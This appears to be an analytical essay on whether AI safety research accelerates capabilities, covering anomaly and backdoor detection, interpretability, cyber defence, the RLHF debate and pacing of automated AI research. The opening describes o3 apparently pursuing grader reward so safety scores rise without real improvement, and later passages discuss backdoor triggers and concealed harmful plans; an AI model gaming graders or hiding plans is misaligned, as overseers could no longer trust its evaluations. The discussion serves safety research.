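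The evidence about o3 comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. The run included no safety training, so it does not show how the released model behaves. It does raise a problem for measuring safety methods. If a model does whatever it predicts will earn reward, safety training may mainly teach it what the safety grader rewards. Its test scores would then rise without a matching improvement in how it behaves when it is not being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

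### Limits of fixed-model comparisons

A single before-and-after test cannot rule out that a method will help other people build stronger models. For example, Sun and colleagues' way of removing conflicts between safety and reasoning could work for any two skills, so a developer could use it to teach a model law without harming its maths. They also report that training became stable when they chose problems of moderate difficulty for each model, but not when they chose problems at random. Developers who care only about capability could use that result too.

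Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that reducing the tax makes developers more likely to include safety features in future systems. This is a good reason to do research like Sun and colleagues', even if some of it has other uses. But a model that is both safe and capable is easier to sell. Bai and colleagues presented this as an advantage of alignment training, since it makes models more user-friendly and easier to deploy.

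Fixed-model comparisons also work only if researchers keep using them. Researchers still commonly hold the model constant in some areas, such as anomaly detection, but this norm can weaken, as it has in research on corrupted images.

Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does. But such benchmarks would not reveal a method that adds 5 points of safety and 15 of capability, because the correlation in that example is zero throughout. Researchers would still have to measure the same model's capability before and after applying the method.

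## Monitoring and systemic safety, where standard benchmarks are few

A fixed-model comparison needs a safety metric that researchers agree on, and some areas have none. Ren and colleagues left transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors out of their correlation study for this reason. The evidence on these areas, and on cyber defence and forecasting, is mostly results on image classifiers, researchers' judgements of their own methods, and recent events in computer security.

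### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors flag inputs unlike those a model normally receives, so that a person can check them or the system can switch to a cautious default. A common measure of their performance is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection performance against ImageNet accuracy for image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers lie along a rising line, so the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better. Some methods improve detection only by making a classifier more accurate, which moves it along this line. Others raise detection above the line with little gain in accuracy, so differential progress is possible in anomaly detection, at least for images.

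A detector of unusual images can work better by using a classifier's internal calculations, which contain more information than its final answer. The classifier gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The simplest detector flags an image as unusual if the highest probability is low. In this made-up example, the classifier has learned only the labels dog, wolf and car.

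| Photograph | Raw scores (dog, wolf, car) | Highest probability | Highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog that looks like a wolf | 10, 8, 0 | 88% | 10 |
| A mushroom | 3, 0, 0 | 91% | 3 |

The mushroom looks more familiar than the dog when judged by probability, because the dog has high scores for two labels. The raw scores rank the photographs correctly. Switching to raw scores therefore improves detection in this case without changing any of the classifier's answers. Hendrycks and Woodside noted that most anomaly detection research likewise leaves the model unchanged.

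They also doubted that greater accuracy would solve the problem. If the trend continued to 100% accuracy, anomaly detection would still be far from perfect, even with nobody trying to fool the detector. Some popular ways of improving accuracy make detection worse. One is mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images.

Other methods do change the model. Outlier Exposure trains a detector on a varied collection of unusual examples, which helps it detect kinds of anomaly not in the collection. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought such work was unlikely to lead to much better ways of choosing training data, because existing methods based on a model's uncertainty were not very powerful and had drawn little on anomaly detection. No test of general capability would measure another risk they noted, which is that an authoritarian government could use anomaly detectors to entrench its power.

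A detector with a high AUROC can be of little use if anomalies are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is at least 94%, yet it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Operators who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the flags real but would add at most 1 percentage point to the AUROC.

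Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder with language models because their training text covers so much that few inputs are clearly new to them. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested several detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The best was a simple one that compares the model's internal representation of an input with its representations of familiar examples. This method does not require improving the model's general ability. But unfamiliar text is often harmless, and a dangerous request can use ordinary words, so success on this task does not show that a detector would catch misuse.

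### Hidden backdoors

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches a model for the secret triggers that activate backdoors, also called trojans. Suppose a face-recognition lock can identify ten employees. For each employee, the method looks for the smallest patch that would make the lock mistake anyone wearing it for that person. If nine of the patches must cover a fifth of the image and the tenth only a fiftieth, somebody has probably planted a trigger for the tenth employee. The recovered patch may look nothing like the real trigger, but engineers can still use it to train the backdoor out of the model.

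Hendrycks and Mazeika saw little chance that this search would help anyone build a more capable model, because it is so specific to finding triggers. Hendrycks and Woodside reached the same view of the whole area, since most of its research develops either attacks specific to trojans or defences against them. Neither pair describes a case in which trojan detection improved general capabilities, but they based their view on what the methods do and did not trace how other researchers later used them.

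In a fixed-model comparison, a removal method that cut the trigger's success rate from 99% to 5% and accuracy on ordinary inputs from 95% to 94% would have a small alignment tax and no measured externality. It could still have other side effects. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that reliable trojan detection might make armed forces more willing to trust AI weapons. They expect the benefit to outweigh this risk, partly because armed forces already have strong reasons to build such weapons and because the same tools make the weapons harder for an enemy to hijack.

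A bigger concern is that this research may not help with the problem that motivates it: an advanced AI system might conceal harmful plans. Most trojans studied up to 2022 only made a classifier choose the wrong label. A harmful tendency that arose during training might be much more complex, and it would have no planted trigger for researchers to find. If the methods do not work on such tendencies, they will do little for safety, even if they have few side effects on capability.

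### Interpretability

Interpretability research, also called transparency research, tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside judged that it was not affecting capabilities research, because its findings had not helped anyone understand how to improve models. They also thought it had not met its own goals, such as finding a function that someone else had planted in a model.

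These two judgements are connected, since interpretability research that explains little will help neither safety nor capabilities. Its lack of side effects in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if it succeeded. Hendrycks and Woodside hoped that good tools would eventually let people predict a model's behaviour in new situations without testing it. A developer could also use such tools to find weaknesses in a design before paying for a full training run.

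An interpretability finding informed the design of a new kind of language model later in 2022. Researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Mrs Okafor" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) turned this behaviour into a small artificial test and used it, along with a similar test of recall, to study state space models, an alternative to the usual transformer that can process long texts with less computation.

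Existing state space models did badly on the tests, so Fu and colleagues designed a new component to do what these models could not. Language models built with it came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point. This was plainly capabilities research, and it used an idea from interpretability. It is less clear how much the idea mattered, since researchers had used similar recall tests for years and might have found the same weakness without it.

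Cases like this led to a debate about whether to publish interpretability research. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, concluded that no single policy suits every finding. They recommended that researchers publish most findings widely, but at first share those with high potential to advance capabilities only with a small trusted group.

This is sensible if researchers can tell the two apart in advance, but the induction heads example suggests that they often can't. A description of how existing models work may not look like a design idea until someone uses it as one. Secrecy also prevents safety researchers outside the trusted group from checking the work or building on it. In terms of the earlier arrival-time example, withholding a finding delays both the hazard and the safeguard, and it helps only if it delays the hazard more.

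Interpretability work could speed up the use of AI even if it left performance unchanged. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that the opacity of neural networks limits their commercial value in fields such as medicine, where people want to oversee decisions. A hospital that rejected an opaque model might buy an equally accurate one that it can inspect.

### Cyber defence and general-purpose models

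In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika rated cyber defence the most tractable of 12 safety problems. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted funders to strongly discourage work that increases the ability to attack. Favouring threat detectors over attack tools works best when they are separate programs.

By 2026, a single general-purpose model could both find and exploit bugs in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that AI can now do this easily and that the standard defences are no longer enough. Language models can also look for logic bugs, where a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, such as an online shop accepting the same refund code twice. Automated tools usually miss these bugs because the program doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways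 of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that the models' general understanding of code mattered more than specialised tools built around them.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install a repair. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts warned that rushed repairs can fail because they change core systems. According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), AI helped find sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and the urgent updates that followed caused limited outages.

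It is less clear how many of that month's larger outages had the same cause. The US director of national intelligence linked an outage at the National Security Agency to the PHP repairs. But Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not responsible. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence the outages were connected.

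Better models could leave software more exposed even if they help attackers and defenders equally. Suppose defenders find a flaw on day *D* and need *I* days to install the repair, while attackers find the same flaw on day *A*. The software is exposed for *D* + *I* − *A* days, or not at all if that number is negative.

| Situation | Defenders find the flaw | Repair installed | Attackers find the flaw | Days exposed |
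|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model on both sides | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 100 | 0 |
| New model finds flaws twice as fast for both | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 50 | 10 |
| Same, but repairs take half as long to install | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 50 | 0 |
| Only defenders have the new model | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 100 | 0 |

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treated a development as neutral if it helps attack and defence equally. The new model in this example helps both sides search for flaws, but it isn't neutral, because it doesn't speed up the installation of repairs. Defenders can close the gap without a more capable model, either by installing repairs faster, as many organisations attempted in November, or by getting the new model before attackers do.

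### Proofs that software is safe

Defenders could escape this race by proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, since a proof can cover every possible input. The usual alternative, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but it can cover only a tiny share of the possibilities. A ten-byte input has 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

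Formal verification means writing a precise statement of what a program should do, called a specification, and then a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had the Claude model write them for 123 widely used open-source libraries, and in the process Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

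Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this task unusually well. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Users therefore need to trust only the checker, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can be sure that a model is honest.

The guarantees are narrower than a reader might expect from the number of libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 small test programs that call on the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes. Each proof concerns whether the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks, and assumes a simplified model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. The online shop could pass such a test and still accept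 the same refund code twice.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for Runtime Verification, a company in this field, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to represent the program and its surroundings. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, the checker can confirm that the two match, but not that the specification describes what people wanted.

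The ability to write these proofs is not specific to defence. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate results. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that sells verification, also attributes the falling cost of verification to better mathematical reasoning in general. Cyber defence now depends heavily on general capability, as Hendrycks and Woodside expected.

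Defensive work need not increase capabilities. Using an existing model to verify a software library, for example, does not change the model. But training a model to write better proofs could increase capabilities, because the proof checker can automatically reward correct reasoning and the model may become better at mathematics and programming in general. Defenders who want to avoid this side effect would do better to apply existing models, write specifications and make repairs easier to install.

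Applications of the same model also differ in how much they help attackers. A proof that a library cannot crash helps an attacker far less than a list of unpatched flaws does, although a failed proof attempt may reveal a flaw. Hendrycks and Mazeika's distinction between defensive and offensive tools is therefore still useful, but it now applies mainly to how people use a model and who gets access to it first.

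### Forecasting tools

Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped that AI forecasting could help political leaders avoid rash decisions in emergencies such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a model with broader knowledge and better reasoning will probably forecast better, and training a model to predict events in general could improve its other abilities.

Some useful tools need little forecasting ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest one that points out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. Suppose a minister puts the chance of a blockade at 30%, the chance of war after a blockade at 20%, and the overall chance of war at 4%. The first two figures imply an overall chance of at least 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so at least one of the three must be wrong. An existing model could catch this without knowing anything about the countries involved.

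Tools that predict rare disasters are much harder to test. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 60% chance that it will not happen in 50 years (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In that case, a forecaster who always said it was impossible would have a slightly better record than one who gave the correct 1%. Hendrycks and Woodside mention the related worry that leaders who rely on forecasts may feel safer than they are and prepare less for events that nobody predicted.

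## Whether useful safety research can avoid advancing capabilities

Backdoor detection and the interpretability research of 2022 seem to have had few side effects on capability, but it is unclear how much they improved safety. People who worried about AI risk developed training on human feedback, but companies adopted it, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in late 2022. Both critics and defenders of the rule against advancing capabilities therefore use this method as their main example.

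### How human-feedback training became a product

Paul Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his decision to work on it. He expected the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI to involve training a model to act in ways that people judge to be good. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this. He wanted to show that a basic version worked, so that people could start on harder problems, such as supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

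The first project succeeded, but the version for language models took about two and a half times as long as Christiano had planned. A 2017 prototype did not look promising, and his colleagues finished the first full project in 2019. The team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members began applying it and eventually formed a separate team, which produced InstructGPT. ChatGPT came out about five years after the first paper.

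People disagree about how much ChatGPT owed to this work. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic named Oliver argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so explained most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, that ChatGPT was built for conversation with ordinary users instead of for programmers, and that OpenAI made it very easy to try. He argued that any such release would have surprised people, because few had noticed how good language models had become. He also pointed out that an earlier OpenAI model trained on both imitation of good replies and human feedback was only modestly better than one trained on imitation alone.

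Oliver later found an apparent natural experiment in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly with some users in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone, without human feedback. If so, human feedback may have mattered little on ordinary tests but a lot once people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. But the guess may be wrong, and Sydney also read web pages, which gave users an extra way to manipulate it.

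Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without attracting much attention. This suggests that the commercial boom depended on OpenAI's decision to release a chatbot as well as on the training method. Human feedback probably made the release easier, but this evidence does not show how much of ChatGPT's success was due to human feedback.

The two sides also tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

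| Estimate | What it covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Oliver | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Oliver supposed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to yearly AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that increase might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. Oliver expected a larger effect because he thought this money would go more directly into general AI and because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano credited it with much less because he thought imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

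All of these numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the argument, but they narrow the disagreement. Even the critic's estimate is only months, and Christiano's still puts him, as he says, among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years.

### Whether incidental acceleration is small

Christiano also argues that the side effects of safety research should be a small part of total progress unless the details of a particular case show otherwise. His reasons are that safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

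A forum comment from the same period, almost certainly by Christiano, estimates that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and completely ignored their work's effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The attribution is based on a reply that refers to the writer's early work on human feedback.

The estimate starts from a guess that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less than that. To get below 1%, the average safety researcher must contribute less than about a third as much to capabilities as someone who works on them full time. Call this fraction *r*. If the 3% figure holds and returns diminish at a steady rate, the speed-up is

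(1 + 0.1*r*)^0.31 − 1.

A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from staff at the AI company Conjecture, used the same fraction to compare harm with benefit. The harm from externalities, as a share of the value of the safety work, is

*A* × *r* × *C*,

where *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, and *C* is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed that *A* is 1% to 10%, *r* is 10% and *C* is 10, so that externalities cancel 1% to 10% of the benefit. The table uses the higher value of *A*.

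| *r* | Speed-up of AI progress | Time saved over ten years | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 11 days | 10% |
| 0.33 | 1% | 5 weeks | 33% |
| 1 | 3% | 3.5 months | 100% |
| 10 | 24% | 23 months | 1,000% |

How much externalities should matter when choosing a project depends largely on *r*, which nobody has measured. They hardly matter if *r* is 0.1, but are the most important consideration if it is 10. The commenter thought many people in AI safety would put *r* near 1, or near 10 for good alignment work.

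An average can also hide rare, large effects. If 99 safety researchers have an *r* of 0.1 and one has an *r* of 100, the average is about 1.1. One invention on the scale of human-feedback training could move the field from the first row of the table to the third. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to worry about a typical safety project, but it is much less reassuring about a project that might become very successful.

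Christiano thinks that when people concerned about safety accelerated AI, they mostly did so on purpose. His example is OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which some of these people expected to be a large advance in capability. If he is right, a rule about the side effects of safety research would not have addressed the main cause of that acceleration.

The forum comment with the estimate of less than 1% was a reply to Hendrycks. He had said that InstructGPT helped ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into general AI. He agreed that the real goal is a better balance between safety and capability, but argued that researchers should not decide what to do by estimating that balance case by case, because they are uncertain, have strong incentives to build more capable models, and can easily convince themselves that a capability will help safety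 later. He thought a simple rule to minimize externalities would be harder to bend.

The forum commenter objected that such a rule can sacrifice a lot of safety progress. It would favour a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability over one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The second project is better unless 1 unit of capability does at least as much harm as 9 units of safety do good. The commenter on the Conjecture post added that giving up 30% of safety topics would set back safety research at least two to four times as much as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

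Hendrycks has the stronger argument about self-deception, which is a real danger when the person making the estimate also wants to do the project. That danger supports a strict rule, but it also supports having someone else make the estimate. In the example, a strict rule gives up nine tenths of the available safety gain.

### Whether small gains compound, and whether others would make them anyway

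The Conjecture post also objects that people overestimate how soon others would have made the same discovery. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one group could have gone unused for years. The post further argues that progress compounds, and includes a graph in which a small early gain grows until dangerous AI arrives much sooner.

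Commenters pointed out that the "small" gain in the graph is roughly a doubling of capability. The mathematics of exponential growth also doesn't support the objection. Suppose capability doubles every year and a project immediately raises it by 10%. Capability then reaches any later level about 50 days (log₂(1.1) years) earlier, whether the project happens one year or ten years beforehand.

Timing matters more if growth is faster than exponential, for instance if the rate of progress is proportional to the square of capability. A 10% gain in capability then divides the remaining time by 1.1, which saves about 11 months when ten years remain but only about a month when one year remains. But in both models, the time saved equals the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The first objection is already about how long that would have been, so compounding adds nothing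 to it.

The post also warns that the effects would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as small. The warning is a fair reply to someone who considers only one project, but it does not rebut the estimate of less than 1%, which already covers every safety researcher.

The post's example of a delayed discovery is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step. According to the post, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game, knew the trick for years before it spread. A commenter doubted that this delay had slowed anything, since the trick became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. The commenter also saw no large gain from training models to reason this way. That second view now looks wrong, because OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 is far more capable than GPT-4o even though the two predict text about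 equally well. It remains unclear whether earlier publicity would have led to reasoning models sooner.

If others would soon have made the same discovery, making it first does less good as well as less harm. This makes the project less important, but it cannot turn a harmful project into a good one. Suppose each year of having a method sooner brings 5 units of benefit and 2 of harm. The project is then worth 3 units if others would have taken one year to find the method, and 9 if they would have taken three. Oliver complained that defenders of human-feedback research had told him both that it was important for them to do it and that someone else would have done it anyway.

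### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Some safety problems appear only in capable models, and some experiments need access that only a developer can give. For example, the study of whether o3 tried to please its grader used model versions saved during an OpenAI training run. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger.

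AI companies also make an argument about influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company develops and publishes safeguards and competition pushes its rivals to match them. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

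The usual reply to the scientific argument is that others will build the models anyway. Safety researchers can meanwhile do work that suits existing models, design experiments that would reveal problems early, and prepare for the next generation. Many of the first results on a new model are easy to get, so someone would find them soon after its release even if no safety researcher had helped build it. Christiano considers a version of this reply the best argument against the importance of his own work. On that argument, he could have waited for others to develop human-feedback training, since most of the follow-up research did not work until models were larger.

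Companies often justify building frontier models on the same premise, that others will build them regardless. But if that is true, safety researchers can study those models instead, provided the developers give them access. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. If that became normal, safety-minded people would have only a weak scientific reason to build the most capable models, and the case for doing so would rest on the influence they gain.

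Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he thinks it would be less effective. Neither measures how much the lead improves safety or speeds up the field, and Amodei's evidence about job candidates comes from his own experience. The argument from influence may be correct, but it has far less support than such a large decision needs.

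### Whether methods must be useful to be adopted

A safety method protects people only if companies use it. Competition gives companies a reason to drop anything that makes a product slower, duller or more expensive, so a rule that favours research with no commercial benefit could lead to methods that are published but never used. The forum comment quoted above argues that many real safety problems are also product problems. Unreliable systems are hard to sell, and models that produced confident falsehoods were a serious obstacle for a company like Google. In machine learning, people often make progress by fixing existing problems.

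Hendrycks replies that making a system more valuable is different from making it more capable. A more honest model may sell better without planning or reasoning any better, and his rule allows work on honesty. This answers the objection for commercially useful safeguards like honesty, but not for human-feedback training, because he counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities.

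Another reply is that companies will develop profitable methods without help. On this view, safety researchers should have left human-feedback training to product teams and worked on its likely failures, such as models that learn to win approval instead of doing what people want. Christiano disagrees because he thinks it is hard to interest other researchers in the failures of a method that nobody has built, and that people learn to build complicated safeguards by building simple ones first. He also thinks human feedback makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers.

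Both replies are partly right, each for a different period. In 2017, few people thought the method practical, so a demonstration could change what others worked on. By 2023, every company with a chatbot had a reason to improve it. Christiano himself says that work on human feedback is not automatically alignment research, and that researchers should explain which important failure it addresses. A safeguard that has little downside in use, but that companies have no particular reason to invent, avoids most of this dispute. Some recent methods for making reasoning models safer come close to this, lowering ability scores by a point or two at most.

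### Whether doing what people want is a capability

Alignment is often defined as getting a model to do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. For most purposes, a model that has an ability but won't use it on request is less capable than one that will. On this view, improving alignment always improves capability, which would explain why people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

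Christiano accepts that human feedback makes models more useful, but denies that it adds much to the abilities that make AI dangerous. He compares avoiding human feedback to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. Such tactics might slow what one dislikes, but they make everyone worse off in the meantime.

His distinction works better for some dangers than for others. The danger that a model will pursue its own goals depends mostly on what it is able to do, and training it to follow instructions may change that very little. But much of the danger that a criminal will use a model comes from its following instructions. A model that knows how to write malicious software is not much use to a criminal if it answers every request with rambling text. Training it to follow instructions can therefore increase the risk of misuse, unless developers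 also train it to refuse harmful requests.

Christiano also argues that delaying such methods creates an overhang, a gap between what models can do and what people have got them to do. Progress looks slow while the gap grows, then speeds up suddenly when someone closes it. A commenter on the Conjecture post gave a numerical example. Suppose some research makes today's AI look a year more advanced, but very powerful AI arrives only half a year sooner, because chips, investment and training new researchers take time anyway. The world loses a year now and regains half a year later. If time close to the danger is worth twice as much, because safety researchers will have better models to study and governments will be paying attention, the gain equals the loss.

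These figures only illustrate the argument. If later time were worth three times as much, the acceleration would be beneficial, and if it were worth the same, the world would lose half a year. Staff at Conjecture reply that nobody knows which abilities are safe to draw out of a given model, so closing the gap quickly means taking that risk sooner. A member of the research group AI Impacts reported that, in preliminary data on several technologies, large advances did not seem to be followed by slower progress. This is evidence against the idea that the world gets much of the time back, though the analysis was unpublished and its statistics were rough.

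### Whether pure safety work can hasten deployment

Safety research could speed up AI development even if it leaves every capability score unchanged. A company is more likely to release a system that it believes to be safe, and customers are more likely to trust it. The resulting revenue could help the company build its next model sooner.

A safeguard could even increase total harm if it leads people to use a system more. If it halves the chance of an accident per use, but people respond by using the system three times as often, the number of accidents rises by half. Experiments that compare the model before and after the safeguard would not reveal this increase, because it comes from customers using the system more.

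Hendrycks acknowledges the effect but considers it very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He adds that the same worry applies to any public discussion of catastrophic risk from AI, which draws attention to how powerful AI could become and could attract investors. A researcher who tried to avoid every such effect would have to stop talking about the danger.

This is a sensible limit, but it makes the strict rule harder to defend. Hendrycks accepts an indirect acceleration because it is small and the benefit is larger, the same reasoning Christiano applies to human feedback. Hendrycks can still argue that capabilities matter more than commercial appeal and are easier to measure. The remaining disagreement is then about the size of the effects.

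A related fear is that a method like human-feedback training hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people and may leave other bad behaviour in place. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models that haven't had this training, and that without it companies would cover up visible problems with cruder fixes. His reply is convincing about the research, but less so about the public, who see only the finished product.

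### When AI systems do the research

The estimates from 2023 assumed that people do the research, which was only partly true by late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

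Automation could make side effects much larger. In the earlier estimate, adding 10% to the number of capabilities researchers sped up progress by 3%. If AI systems do most of the research, an alignment method that makes them 10% more productive, perhaps by making them follow instructions more reliably or report their failures honestly, could have a similar effect. One small team could then cause an acceleration that, according to the 2023 comment, was too large for a tenth of the whole field to cause.

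Automation also lets companies decide what each model works on. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help improve the capabilities of future ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version for each new model that advances the frontier. The company could use the model for safety research in the meantime. This applies differential technological development to AI labour by giving safety researchers the better tool first.

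The rule requires Anthropic to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a model that debugs the company's training software may be doing both. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a stricter version that mostly avoids this problem. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later, a company would be allowed to use a new model only to test that model's safety. An auditor would hold a digital fingerprint of the model to prove when the period began. However, the model could not do other safety research during that time.

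Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and to protect the model from theft. Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of such measures: Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

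| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
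| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland gives a median of 2 to 3 days but thinks it is slightly too low. Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new generation of models, so the delays accumulate, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that the company maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. Both groups used the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

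Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks while the arrival of dangerous AI hardly changes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether outsiders could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs that the company had relabelled as a safety measure. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt someone to blow the whistle.

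These figures also give a sense of scale for the argument about human feedback. Christiano estimates that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, which is more than a six-week training delay would push it back. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different people and methods, but it suggests that one company's modest pause cannot undo a large acceleration.

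Slowing the whole field requires cooperation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project goes further and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

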